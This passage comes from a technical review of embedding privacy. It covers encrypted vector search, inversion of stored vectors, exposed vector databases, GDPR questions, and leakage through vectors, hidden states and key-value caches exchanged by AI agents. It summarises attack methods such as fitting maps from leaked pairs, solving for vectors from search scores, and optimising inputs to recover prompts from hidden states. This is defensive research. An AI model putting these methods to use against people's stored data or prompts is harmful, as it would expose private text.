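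The noise determines how accurate searches are. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) guarantees that if one document is closer to the query than another by more than a tolerance β, it stays closer after encryption. With β = 0.1, documents at distances of 0.50 and 0.65 keep their order, while those at 0.50 and 0.55 may swap. The encryption is meant to hide the coordinates, but the server can still calculate approximate distances, which it uses to search.

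In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested DCPE and two schemes designed to keep users from retrieving each other's documents. One, Trans-RAG, gives each group of documents its own rotation and adds noise and a slight distortion. The other appends group-specific numbers to each vector. They fitted a least-squares map to pairs of original and protected vectors, and counted the attack as successful when searches with the recovered vectors returned at least 80% of the correct top ten results. They also measured how many pairs an attacker needs to forge a query that the protected database will answer. The ranges cover three encoders, with 384 to 1,024 numbers per vector.

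| Scheme | Pairs to recover vectors | Pairs to forge a query |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 300 | – |
| Trans-RAG | 300–400 | 500–1,800 |
| DCPE | 300–400 | 500–1,200 |
| Appended numbers | 200–300 | 200–300 |

Even unprotected vectors took 300 pairs, because the attacker still had to fit a map from examples, although the correct map would leave the vectors unchanged. The schemes therefore added almost no protection against an attacker with pairs. Longer vectors didn't help much either, since most of the variation in each space lies in a few hundred directions at most. The counts are approximate because Nouyep and colleagues increased the number of pairs in steps of 100 or more and used a single sample. They also assumed that the attacker gets the pairs by colluding with the hosting company, which is harder than opening an account.

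Nobody appears to have tried unpaired translation on vectors protected by distance-preserving encryption. The argument about rotations applies here too, though with less certainty. An attacker can remove the common scale by rescaling the vectors to length 1 and reduce the noise by averaging within clusters, but strong noise could still make the later steps that work with individual vectors fail.

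*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes CAPRISE, a scheme that encrypts stored vectors and queries differently, so that distances between a query and the records remain meaningful but distances among the records do not. A thief who copies only the database should therefore lack the table of similarities that unpaired translation needs. A server that observes many searches could still rebuild much of that table over time, because two records that are close to the same queries are probably close to each other.

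### Searching encrypted vectors

Conventional encryption would hide the vectors completely, but the database couldn't compare them. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose a client encrypts the query (3, 4) and the server holds the document vector (4, 3) unencrypted. The server multiplies the encrypted 3 by 4 and the encrypted 4 by 3, then adds the results to get the dot product, 24, in encrypted form. Only the client can decrypt it.

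What encryption protects depends on whether it covers the query, the stored vectors or both. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) encrypts the query but leaves the document vectors readable on the server, so it doesn't protect a stolen database. *Encrypted Vector Similarity Computations Using Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (Serengil, 2025) does the reverse in a face-recognition system, where the stored vectors are encrypted and a phone supplies a readable query. Because the query is readable, a simpler form of encryption that supports only addition is enough. *PRAG* (2026) encrypts both. If the keys are kept elsewhere, a thief who copies a database of encrypted vectors can't invert or translate them, regardless of what the thief knows about the encoder.

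Encrypting queries hardly affects search quality, but it makes searching slow. In 315 trials, *SHARD* compared encrypted queries with readable document vectors, and the errors were so small that the top result never changed. On a desktop computer, scoring 128 documents took between 2.4 and 3.0 seconds, and the client had to download 30 megabytes of encrypted scores. An earlier system searched a million documents in about 0.6 seconds, but only because the client first reduced them to 40 candidates using compressed, unencrypted copies of the vectors. Encrypting the document vectors as well is even slower, and *SHARD* describes it as too computationally demanding for searching a million documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, also identifies the amount of computation and communication required as the main obstacle.

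Encrypted search can still reveal which records it returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that sees only the identification numbers of the results, not the text, vectors or queries. Records that keep appearing together are probably about the same subject. For each pair of records, the attacker calculates the Jaccard index of the two sets of queries that returned them, then uses these values to group the records.

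The groups have no names, so the attacker needs some outside knowledge. An attacker who watched 2,000 searches with 100 results each, and knew the categories of 1% of the records, correctly sorted 84% of news articles into four categories. Accuracy was 65% for questions on ten subjects and 47% for medical exam questions on 21 subjects. With only 100 searches, accuracy on news was still 80%. When the attacker knew only the approximate size of each category, accuracy was 67% for news but 7% for the medical questions, worse than always guessing the largest category.

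Zhang, He and colleagues repeated the test on a search system that uses DCPE. At the strongest setting, the system found only 69% to 77% of the right results, yet the attacker with 1% of the labels did almost as well as before. Giving records new identification numbers from time to time weakened the attack considerably, if the server couldn't connect the old numbers with the new. Cryptographic methods that hide which records a search touches would stop the attack, but they would also make the system slower and increase data traffic.

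Secure hardware is the main alternative. Some processors have a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The owner checks that the right program is running there, then sends it the decryption key. The program decrypts the vectors and compares them with ordinary arithmetic, which avoids slow homomorphic calculations. However, the owner has to trust the manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the vectors. The pattern of memory use can also reveal which records a search touches unless the program is written to hide it. The paper on scrambled token vectors lists such processors among strong but computationally demanding protections, but the only timing it gives, several seconds per generated token, is for homomorphic encryption.

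### Access control

Many leaks occur because the database returns documents to people who shouldn't see them, which requires no attack on the geometry. Nouyep and colleagues divided 3,600 medical documents among nine sets of access rules. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and 86% of the passages returned were forbidden. DCPE, Trans-RAG and the scheme with appended numbers each reduced both rates to zero.

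An ordinary filter that removes forbidden documents before ranking did just as well on search quality. Both approaches found 44% of the relevant passages the user was allowed to see, compared with 28% when forbidden passages crowded them out. The geometric schemes do free the database from storing the access rules. But when the researchers clustered the protected vectors, the groups matched the rules almost perfectly, so the database could still be used to work out which documents belonged together. Nouyep and colleagues recommend that a trusted server authenticate every query, since someone who has learned the transformation could otherwise submit forged queries.

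Giving each customer a separate store limits what one breach exposes, because a thief who breaks into one store may get too few vectors for unpaired translation. Separate keys also block the attack in which someone uploads documents to obtain pairs, because those pairs reveal only the attacker's own rotation. Secret rotations are most useful here, provided each customer has a separate key. The scheme with appended numbers shares one rotation among all groups, so an attacker can learn it from their own documents and then needs only one pair from the target group.

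Changing the keys regularly gives an attacker fewer pairs under any one key. It helps less if the attacker can recognise the same record before and after a change, because a known text then also supplies a pair under the new key. *SHARD* could link more than 99% of records across two versions with different keys, using either the unrotated part of each vector or the length of the rotated part.

Most applications can also avoid handing out vectors. A search needs to return only documents or their IDs, and a user who never receives a vector has nothing to invert, even if they identify the encoder. If a service must release noisy vectors, it should generate the noise once for each record and reuse it for every request. If it added new noise each time, someone could request the same record 100 times and average the results, cutting the noise to a tenth.

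None of this helps once somebody copies the database. Ordinary disk encryption protects a stolen backup if the key is stored elsewhere. But a running database has to decrypt its vectors to search them, so an intruder who controls it can read them too.

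## Vector databases as stores of readable data

An intruder who gets into a running vector database often doesn't need to invert the embeddings, because many databases store the source text next to them. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, explains that the database needs the original content to be useful. A chatbot, for example, needs the text of the passages to write its answers. Inversion therefore adds risk mainly where the owner has removed the text, encrypted it or stored it elsewhere.

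### What a record contains and who can read it

A typical record in a vector database holds an ID, a vector, the chunk of text the vector was computed from, and metadata such as a file name or date. Turbopuffer, the database behind Cursor's code search, can compute embeddings for its customers. According to turbopuffer's *Embedding*, this feature always stores the source document with the vector, and customers can read and export both. Cursor's privacy mode, by contrast, leaves out the readable code, so the same database can hold full text for one customer and only vectors for another.

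The customer's staff and applications can read the records, and so can anyone who obtains an access key. In Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*, researchers report finding 959 public servers running Flowise, a tool for building chatbots. A simple flaw let them past the login on 438, where they found a couple of dozen secrets, including keys to Pinecone accounts. A hosting company can usually read whatever its servers have to search. Backups contain further copies, often under different permissions. Logs can also contain copies, and Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters* mentions embeddings among the data that monitoring tools may send outside an organisation.

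What a thief gains from inversion depends on what else is in the copy:

| What the owner stored | What a thief reads directly | What inversion could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors and full text | The text | Almost nothing |
| Vectors and IDs, with the text elsewhere | File names, dates and other metadata | The subject, some details or the wording |
| Text redacted before embedding | The redacted text | Almost nothing |
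| Text redacted after embedding | The redacted text | Possibly the removed names and numbers |

The last two rows differ only in the order of the steps. Legit Security and Orca advise companies to remove personal details from documents before indexing them. If a company embeds the original document and later removes names from the stored text, it still has vectors computed from text containing those names.

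### Documented exposures

Legit Security's researchers looked for vector databases that anyone on the internet could open, and found about 30 with corporate or private data. One held an engineering company's private emails, and others held financial records, job applicants' resumes and customers' purchases. The researchers could read them without special tools, and could also have changed the contents of several, including a medical chatbot's patient database. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) reports hundreds of exposed systems, but that total includes chatbot tools such as Flowise, which must account for most of it. Owners have since secured most of the servers.

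UpGuard (2025), another security company, surveyed 1,170 internet-facing servers running Chroma in April 2025. About a third of them, 406, returned data to anonymous visitors. Chroma requires a login only if the owner turns that on. Most of the open databases contained only simple experiments, so fewer than 406 were serious leaks.

UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025) describes a database that held personal data. It belonged to My Jedai, a small Russian chatbot company, and contained 341 collections of documents. Many held harmless web pages, but one held survey answers from people who design templates for the Australian company Canva, along with 571 email addresses. UpGuard's researchers found this collection by searching the text for "gmail.com". They notified My Jedai on 1 May 2025, and the company secured the database by the next day.

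Orca's researchers found medical records, facial recognition data and passwords in open databases on several platforms. One database contained a company's support tickets, in which customers had sent their passwords to the support team. The researchers used those passwords to get into customers' accounts on other services. A database's own search makes such data easier to find. If the server embeds queries itself, a stranger can search for passages close in meaning to "password" without knowing which encoder the server uses.

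Requiring a login may not be enough to protect the stored data. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) describes a flaw in when Chroma's Python server checks a visitor's identity. Someone without an account could run their own programs on a vulnerable server, which would expose the vectors and any readable text.

In all the exposures that Legit Security, UpGuard and Orca describe, the researchers read the stored text directly. Legit Security mentions inversion only as something an attacker could do with the vectors. Versa's summary of "real-world incidents" includes attacks that reconstruct text from vector databases, but this is the only kind of incident on the list without a named example. Versa also counts a laboratory experiment on poisoned training data as a real-world incident, so the label doesn't mean that a breach took place.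 Still, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody inverts stolen vectors, because a thief can do it on their own computer, where the victim has no logs.

### Recovering pages from their images' vectors

Some search systems use page images instead of extracted text, which preserves tables and diagrams. The images may be stored separately under stricter access rules, so an intruder in the database gets only the vectors. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested how much of a page someone could rebuild from those vectors.

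Their main target was Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B, a public model that divides a page into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and computes a vector of 320 numbers for each. The average test page had 1,241 vectors, or about 397,000 numbers, compared with the 768 that GTR produces for a whole passage. The query also becomes several vectors, and the score of a page is

S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ),

where the qᵢ are the query's vectors and the dⱼ are the page's. Each query vector counts only its best match on the page, so the order of the page's vectors makes no difference to the search.

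The attacker has the stored vectors, a set of public encoders and a large collection of public documents. The attack has three steps:

1. **Identify the encoder.** The length and number of the vectors narrow 13 candidates down to about three on average. The attacker embeds 2,000 public pages with each remaining candidate and picks the one whose vectors come closest to the stolen ones. This gave the right answer in all 26,000 trials, each based on a single page.
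2. **Work out the page's shape.** The database stores the vectors row by row, and squares directly above one another tend to look alike. If a page has 1,240 vectors and those 31 places apart are the most similar, the page is probably 31 squares wide and 40 high. For the main target, this worked for 99.2% of pages.
3. **Draw the page.** An image generator turns random noise into a page in 50 steps, guided by the vectors. A network trained to predict one best image would average over all the letters that might fit and produce a blur, whereas a generator settles on one version.

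Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 682,818 public pages, which took about 23 hours on one data-centre processor. They tested it on 2,000 pages from textbooks, company filings, industrial manuals and similar documents. They ran text-recognition software on the drawn pages and the originals, then counted how many of the original words reappeared. They counted "sensitive tokens" (numbers, capitalised words and acronyms) separately. They also used each drawn page as a query and checked whether its source ranked first among 19,252 pages.

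| Vectors available to the attacker | Words recovered | Sensitive tokens recovered | Source page ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 47.4% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| Merged, 3 to 1 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Merged, 9 to 1 | 8.1% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23.1% | 21.2% | 93.5% |
| No inversion: the most similar public page | 23.4% | 14.6% | 19.9% |

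The last row is a useful baseline, because documents of the same kind share many words. An attacker who took the closest page from the public collection would have 23% of the words. The attack on unprotected vectors does about twice as well, and three times as well on sensitive tokens. Without any vectors, the generator produced only 0.1% of the right words, so the matches depended on the vectors.

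About half of the words on the drawn pages were wrong, though, and a thief couldn't easily tell which. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing a page several times and trusting only what stays the same, but they didn't test this. In one statistical table, the attack recovered 59 of 60 numbers exactly and changed a 58 to a 53. That table was chosen as an illustration and isn't typical, but it shows that a wrong digit can look as clear as a right one. The "sensitive" category also includes the first word of many ordinary sentences, so 45% is not the share of secrets recovered.

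The 98.4% figure measures how faithful the drawings are. It doesn't indicate a separate danger, because someone who already has a document can look it up without drawing anything. A different encoder ranked the source first 97.7% of the time, so the score doesn't depend on judging the drawings with the same encoder.

Pooling, a common way to save space by merging similar vectors, cut word recovery to about 8%, well below the baseline. Search kept 99.2% of its quality when vectors were pooled 3 to 1, and 97.8% at 9 to 1. Liu and colleagues caution that they showed resistance only to the attacks they tried. Pooled vectors also retain some information about the source page, whose median rank was 496 or 724, compared with 9,626 by chance.

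Shuffling doesn't reduce search quality, but each vector still carries traces of where its square was on the page. In under an hour, Liu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate those positions, with an average error of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns. Putting the vectors back in roughly the right order restored most of the attacker's ability to match a drawing to its source. It restored much less of the text, because whole lines often appeared at the wrong height. Word recovery only equalled the baseline, although the attack still found more sensitive tokens than the baseline did.

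The attack worked much less well on a second public model, ColQwen3.5-4.5B. The source ranked first for 70.2% of pages, but the attack recovered only 7.9% of words, below that model's baseline of 22.3%. After shuffling, restoring the order raised the share of sources ranked first to just 11.2%. Liu and colleagues used less training data for this model, but that doesn't explain the gap, since a generator trained on a similarly reduced collection recovered 55.5% of words from the first model. The second model also works at a lower resolution and stores fewer vectors per page, but Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which of its properties weakened the attack.

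The 47% figure therefore describes one model, and others may leak far less or more. Both models belong to the same family, and the experiments didn't cover private encoders, noise or encryption. Still, a company that secures its page images but leaves the vectors in a less protected database could be exposing much of the pages' content.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* was the eighth entry in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, embedding inversion, poisoned documents, and unwanted changes in a chatbot's behaviour. OWASP warns that attackers can use inversion to recover significant amounts of the source text, and cites Song and Raghunathan as well as Li and colleagues.

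OWASP mostly recommends measures to control access: detailed permissions, strict separation between groups of users, checks on incoming documents, and logs that nobody can alter. It recommends nothing aimed specifically at inversion, such as encrypting the vectors. That is reasonable for a database full of readable text, where access control protects the text and the vectors together. It is less helpful to an owner who has moved the text elsewhere and wants to know how carefully to guard the vectors.

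Vector and embedding weaknesses now rank ninth in the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, according to SC Media. OWASP already listed inversion in 2025, although Versa describes it as an addition to the entry. By Versa's account, the second-ranked entry, on sensitive information disclosure, now counts embeddings among the places where data can leak, alongside logs and retrieved documents. This may be the more useful change, because a security team that works through that entry would have to consider its vectors even if it never reached the ninth.

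### When an embedding is personal data

European data protection law applies to information about an identifiable person. An embedding of a customer's complaint might be covered when held by the company that received the complaint, but not when held by a storage provider that sees only numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar difference between two holders in a 2025 case that did not involve embeddings.

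After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with identifying details replaced so that linking a comment to its writer required further information. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

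The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the supervisor did not have to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects to establish that.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. They may fall outside the definition for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned.
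- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. It applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but those rules define personal data in the same way as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* therefore concludes that the ruling is directly relevant to companies. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* describes the test for a recipient as whether it could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used".

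Applying that test to embeddings takes some interpretation because different information is missing. Deloitte had readable comments without the writers' names, whereas a storage provider may have a customer's email address attached to a vector it can't read. The provider can link that vector to a person without inverting it, so removing the encoder doesn't make the record anonymous.

The case is harder when the holder has only vectors and random IDs. If the vectors came from a public or commercial encoder, the holder can probably identify and query that encoder. Vec2text recovered most of the full names in short hospital notes under those conditions, so it is safer to treat the vectors as personal data, at least for short texts.

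A holder who can't query the encoder has a better argument that the vectors are not personal data than one who can. Cheap unpaired translation has weakened that argument, but it doesn't establish that the vectors are personal data, because identifying a person takes more than learning the subject of a text. A few thousand vectors from an unknown encoder, with no metadata, might reasonably fall outside the definition for that holder. The argument would be harder to defend for a million vectors from one company, especially if the holder knows which company and has some of the matching documents. The answer can also change as methods improve, so a holder relying on this argument would need to review it.

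The original company still has its duties. By the reasoning in the SRB case, a company that collects people's messages and passes the embeddings to a host should tell those people about the host, even if the host can't identify anyone.

### Deletion requests and breach notices

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company that deletes someone's message but keeps its embedding may still be able to read the message, since it normally knows the encoder. Deleting both is safer, but requires a record of which vectors came from which document, and a search of caches, backups and old collections as well as the live database. Old collections are easy to overlook. Turbopuffer's customers, for example, have to reload their data when they change embedding models, which can leave the old vectors behind. If one chunk mentions several people, the company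 may need to edit the text and embed it again.

When backups are hard to edit, destroying the encryption key can help, but only if the vectors were conventionally encrypted. Destroying a secret rotation or losing access to the encoder is not equivalent, because someone may still be able to translate the vectors into another model's embedding space.

The GDPR ties the duty to report a breach to the risk for the people affected. That risk depends on what the thief can do with the data, and someone with an account at the right encoder company can read vectors that the storage provider could not. The provider should therefore tell its customer even if only vectors were stolen, since the customer knows which texts they represent.

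The GDPR also excuses companies from telling the affected people if encryption or a similar measure made the data unintelligible to the thief. Ordinary embeddings don't meet that standard when the encoder is available. If the database held the text too, the company should assess the breach as a leak of text. If it held only vectors, the assessment should cover the encoder, the length of the chunks, the number of vectors and any metadata stored with them. Leaking the vectors of short notes embedded with a commercial encoder is close to leaking the notes. With long chunks and a private encoder, a thief is more likely to learn the subjects than the exact wording, but even that can do harm if the subject is a diagnosis and the file name identifies the patient.

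## Agents and organisations that exchange or publish vectors

Some owners share their vectors deliberately, whereas a breach exposes them without the owner's consent. A hospital may share vectors to let another hospital search its records. AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task using tools and other agents, may exchange vectors because this is faster than writing messages. Three ways of sharing vectors differ in who sees them.

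| Practice | Who sees the vectors | What they can usually do already |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing embeddings | Anyone | Query the encoder, since readers need its name to use the vectors |
| Searching across organisations | The partner, and perhaps a coordinator | Fit a map between the two encoders from public texts |
| Passing latent messages between agents | The receiving agent, and anyone who can read shared memory or logs | Run the same model on the message |

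A thief may not know which encoder made a stolen vector, but a legitimate recipient nearly always does, because the vector would otherwise be of little use. Deliberate sharing therefore tends to give the recipient the highest level of attacker knowledge, at which text is easiest to recover.

### Published embeddings

An agent that needs an outside service, such as an eye clinic's appointment system, first has to find one. Early agents advertised themselves in plain text. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the Agent Cards of Google's A2A protocol, which were simple JSON files at a standard web address. Keyword searches miss services described in different words from the query, so *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes encoding each agent's profile as a vector, with similar agents close together. *Mod-X* (Ioannides, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) proposes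 a registry where a flight-booking agent would list an embedding beside its name and operations (search, price, book and cancel).

Such a vector reveals nothing new if it is made from text that the agent publishes anyway. It could leak private information if the owner embeds something longer, such as internal instructions or a client list, and publishes the vector beside a short description. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026) describes a cautious design in which embeddings are an optional part of an agent's public record. The record describes the agent's abilities only coarsely and includes cryptographic commitments to the details.

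Searching for a service can also reveal something about the searcher. In *SemDHT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a directory with no central server, in which everyone uses the same encoder. The searcher's computer embeds a request, finds which of 16 regions of the embedding space it falls in, and reduces its position within that region to short codes. It then hashes these with a label for the type of interface to get the keys under which other computers store matching services.

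The keys look random, but there are few possible keys. At one setting from the experiments, each interface type has 16 × 8 × 3 = 384 precise keys and 16 broad ones. For the 1,433 types in the test collection, that makes 573,200 combinations, which anyone could hash within seconds to look up what a key means. The lookup would reveal the type of interface but little about the request, because a search at this setting reaches about 73% of the compatible services.

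Agents within an organisation may also share a memory that stores vectors of past episodes, so that one agent can find another's experience with a similar task. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers could use a large store of this kind to infer how a whole organisation operates. They could do this without recovering any text, for example by counting the vectors close to the vector for "supplier dispute" each month, if the records carried dates.

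Publishing embeddings as research data is riskier. Suppose a hospital can't release its clinical notes, so it publishes their embeddings for others to train classifiers on. Researchers need to know the encoder to classify new notes, and an attacker needs to know it to use vec2text. The hospital could withhold the encoder's name, but this would make the data less useful, and a large release would still give an attacker plenty of vectors for unpaired translation. The hospital also couldn't recall the data when inversion methods improved.

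### Searching across organisations with different encoders

*FedBridge* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system for organisations, such as hospitals, law firms or scientific data centres, that want to search one another's collections but use different encoders. Embedding everything again would be slow, and some organisations may not want to change encoders. In this system, each organisation keeps its own database, or silo, and registers its address and the name of its encoder. A user can then choose a different encoder for the query.

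FedBridge makes the vectors comparable by embedding a small public dataset with both the silo's encoder and the query encoder, then fitting a matrix to the pairs. The fit takes seconds and uses the same least-squares criterion as ALGEN. ALGEN's attacker needs leaked pairs, but anyone who can run both encoders in FedBridge can create pairs from public data, so keeping the matrix secret would protect very little.

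Suppose a silo that uses the imaginary encoder B holds the vector for "Interest rates rose". A partner that uses encoder A can use a map to translate the vector into A's space and find that it matches a search for "finance". An eavesdropper with the same map and a list of possible topics could do the same calculation to find out what the record is about, so a map that works for search also works for attribute inference.

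Recovering the wording takes a more precise map than search does, so a rough map might support search without revealing many details. This helps only if the silo's encoder is private, because a recipient with access to a public encoder can ignore the map and run vec2text on the original vectors.

Whichever side compares the vectors, the user's or the silo's, has to receive the other side's and could try to invert them. If the silo does the comparison, it receives the query's vector. The query may be the most sensitive text in the exchange, for example when a law firm checks whether a client's unreleased design infringes a patent.

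Even a silo that keeps its vectors can reveal them through its search scores. Suppose the user doesn't know a record's vector (x, y) in A's space. Searching for the sleeping dog, (3, 4), returns a dot product of 0, and searching for the napping puppy, (4, 3), returns 7. This gives two equations:

3x + 4y = 0
4x + 3y = 7

The only solution is (4, −3), the vector for "Interest rates rose". With 768 numbers per vector, 768 suitable queries would be enough. In practice a search returns scores only for the best matches, so the user would have to choose queries that each rank the record among them. A silo can make the vector harder to recover by rounding its scores, returning only the order of the results, or limiting the number of queries. But rounding or withholding scores also makes it harder to combine results from several silos.

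### Why an embedding can't seal an offer

Two negotiating agents may each want to fix an offer before seeing the other's. Cryptographers do this with a commitment, a value that the sender publishes before revealing the offer. The value must hide the offer until then, and it must bind the sender, so that they can't reveal a different one.

Sharing an offer as an embedding doesn't hide it. If the offer is one of 1,000 known wordings, such as "We will pay $4.1 million for the licence" with different prices, anyone with the encoder can embed all 1,000 and pick the one closest to the shared vector. The right wording will have a cosine similarity of 1 with that vector, apart from tiny rounding differences. Embedding all 1,000 would cost less than a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues gave.

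A salted cryptographic hash solves the problem. The sender chooses a long random number r, the salt, and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where m is the offer, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that one follows the other. To open the commitment, the sender reveals r and m, and anyone can recalculate c. An attacker with the same 1,000 wordings would also have to guess the salt, and a 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The sender can't switch to another offer either, because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

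Without the salt, an attacker could hash all 1,000 offers and compare the results, just as with embeddings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues use an unsalted hash to tie each service to its description. That is enough because the description is public and only needs protection against changes.

Embeddings are also poor at separating numbers. The vec2text reconstruction with a wrong birth date and birthplace still had a cosine of 0.99 with the original. This weakness could protect the offer from someone who has only a translated vector, but not from someone with the encoder, who can look for a cosine of 1.

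Suppose the translation has a cosine of 0.80 with the true vector, and its error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions. If a wrong offer has a cosine of 0.99 with the right one, its cosine with the translation is about 0.008 lower than the right offer's, and the error shifts that gap by about 0.003 either way. If all 999 wrong offers were that similar to the right one, about four would outrank it on average. At a cosine of 0.999, the gap shrinks to 0.0008 and the shift to about 0.001, so about 200 would outrank the right offer, and the attacker would learn that the message was an offer for a licence but not the price.

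Because similar texts have similar vectors, an embedding is also a poor way to hold a sender to exact wording. Different computers can calculate slightly different vectors for the same text, so SemDHT needs a reference program or a shared rounding rule. Without such a rule, someone checking an embedding would have to accept near matches, and the sender could then claim to have offered a slightly different price.

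Adding random words to the offer before embedding it wouldn't replace the salt, because the vector would probably still reflect the offer's meaning. Publishing an ordinary embedding beside a salted hash, perhaps to make the offer searchable, would expose what the hash is meant to hide. An agent that wants to be found can instead publish a broad description and a salted hash of the details.

### What a latent message contains

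When agents communicate in text, the sender generates a message one token at a time, and the receiver has to process it from the beginning. A latent message skips this by transferring numbers from inside the sender's model. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviewed 18 works on the idea and found three main kinds of message:

- **Input vectors** represent individual tokens before the model's first layer. Liu calls them embeddings, but they are not embeddings of whole texts.
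- **Hidden states** are the outputs of a layer, with one vector for each token. They reflect the token's context as well as the token itself.
- **Key-value caches** contain two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. As the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate how much weight each earlier token should get, then combines the values in those proportions.

All three normally contain numbers for each token, whereas a text embedding has a fixed length. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 numbers per token in the hidden states of a single layer, or about 4.1 million for a 1,000-token prompt. A full key-value cache in the similar Llama-2-7B has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers per token. The message grows with the text, so the capacity limit that makes long texts hard to recover from one embedding doesn't apply. An agent that sends only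 the last token's hidden state is an exception, since that message has a fixed size.

A cache can also reveal more than a written message, because it covers everything the sender's model processed, including private instructions and retrieved documents, and not just the text it generated. For example, an agent asked for a meeting time might reply "Tuesday at 3" while its cache still contains information about the medical appointment that ruled out Monday.

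Twelve of the 18 works that Liu reviewed assume that the sender and receiver use the same model. The receiver can then continue from the cache as if it had read the sender's context, which is the purpose of sending it. A dishonest receiver could therefore load the cache and prompt its own model to repeat the text, without needing an inversion method. An eavesdropper with a copy of the model could do the same.

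### Recovering prompts from hidden states

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) tested whether prompts can be recovered from hidden states deep inside a model, which were once thought too abstract to reveal them. It covered two situations in which outsiders receive hidden states. In one, a user's device runs a model's first layers and a server runs the rest. In the other, an auditor inspects hidden states for signs of errors or misuse.

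Their first attacks assume that the attacker has the model's weights:

1. The attacker starts with placeholder input vectors, one for each token.
2. They run these through the model up to the layer in question and measure how far the result is from the observed hidden states.
3. They adjust the input vectors to reduce the difference, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. They replace each final vector with the token whose input vector is most similar.

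Direct adjustment became unstable at deep layers, so Dong and colleagues built each input vector from a fixed set of directions and adjusted only the weights on those directions. For Llama-3-8B, this means finding about 4,000 values per token instead of choosing among more than 120,000 tokens. The table shows results for 479 short prompts on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers.

| Layer | Method | Exact match | Token F1 |
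|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct adjustment | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Fixed directions | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | Fixed directions | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | Fixed directions | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Fixed directions | 4% | 56 |

Prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers, but recovery is still possible. Prompt length affected recovery much less than text length does with text embeddings. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.88. Many of the errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". With a Qwen model specialised in code, the attack recovered 64% of the longest prompts in one coding collection exactly.

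Recovery was much worse when the attacker had only a related model. On long mental-health prompts, the attack reached an F1 of about 91 with the target model's own weights. Against a version of Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical data, an attacker with the original Llama-3 reached only 32, or 43 after training their copy to imitate the target. Against Llama-3.1, the figures were 28 and 31.

An attacker who can send prompts to the target and observe its hidden states can avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues trained a separate model on pairs of prompts and hidden states to translate hidden states into text, without using the target's weights. When short prompts resembled its training data, it recovered 61% of them exactly. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it reached an F1 of 81.6. It did badly on coding prompts after training on general ones. Rounding, noise and two other defences couldn't stop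 this attack without making the target model much less useful.

Agents that send hidden states expose the same kind of data that Dong and colleagues studied, although the study didn't include messages between agents. A model calculates its keys and values from its hidden states, so the results are also evidence about key-value caches, but less direct.

### Filtering a cache before sending it

In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested caches directly and trained a filter to protect them. In their experiments, each agent has a task and some private information, and the agents communicate only through caches. The attacker knows the model family and sees some or all of the caches, perhaps through logs or a compromised agent, then trains a decoder to reconstruct the private information.

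Training is a contest between the filter and the decoders. Each decoder learns to reduce its reconstruction loss, L_rec, which is low when it assigns a high probability to the true private text. The filter learns to minimise

L_task − β Σᵢ L_rec⁽ⁱ⁾,

where L_task measures how badly the agents do their task, the sum covers all the agents, and β sets how much weight privacy gets. The two take turns, so the filter faces a better decoder each time. The paper's main formula has the sign of the privacy term reversed, which would reward leakage, but its training algorithm has it right.

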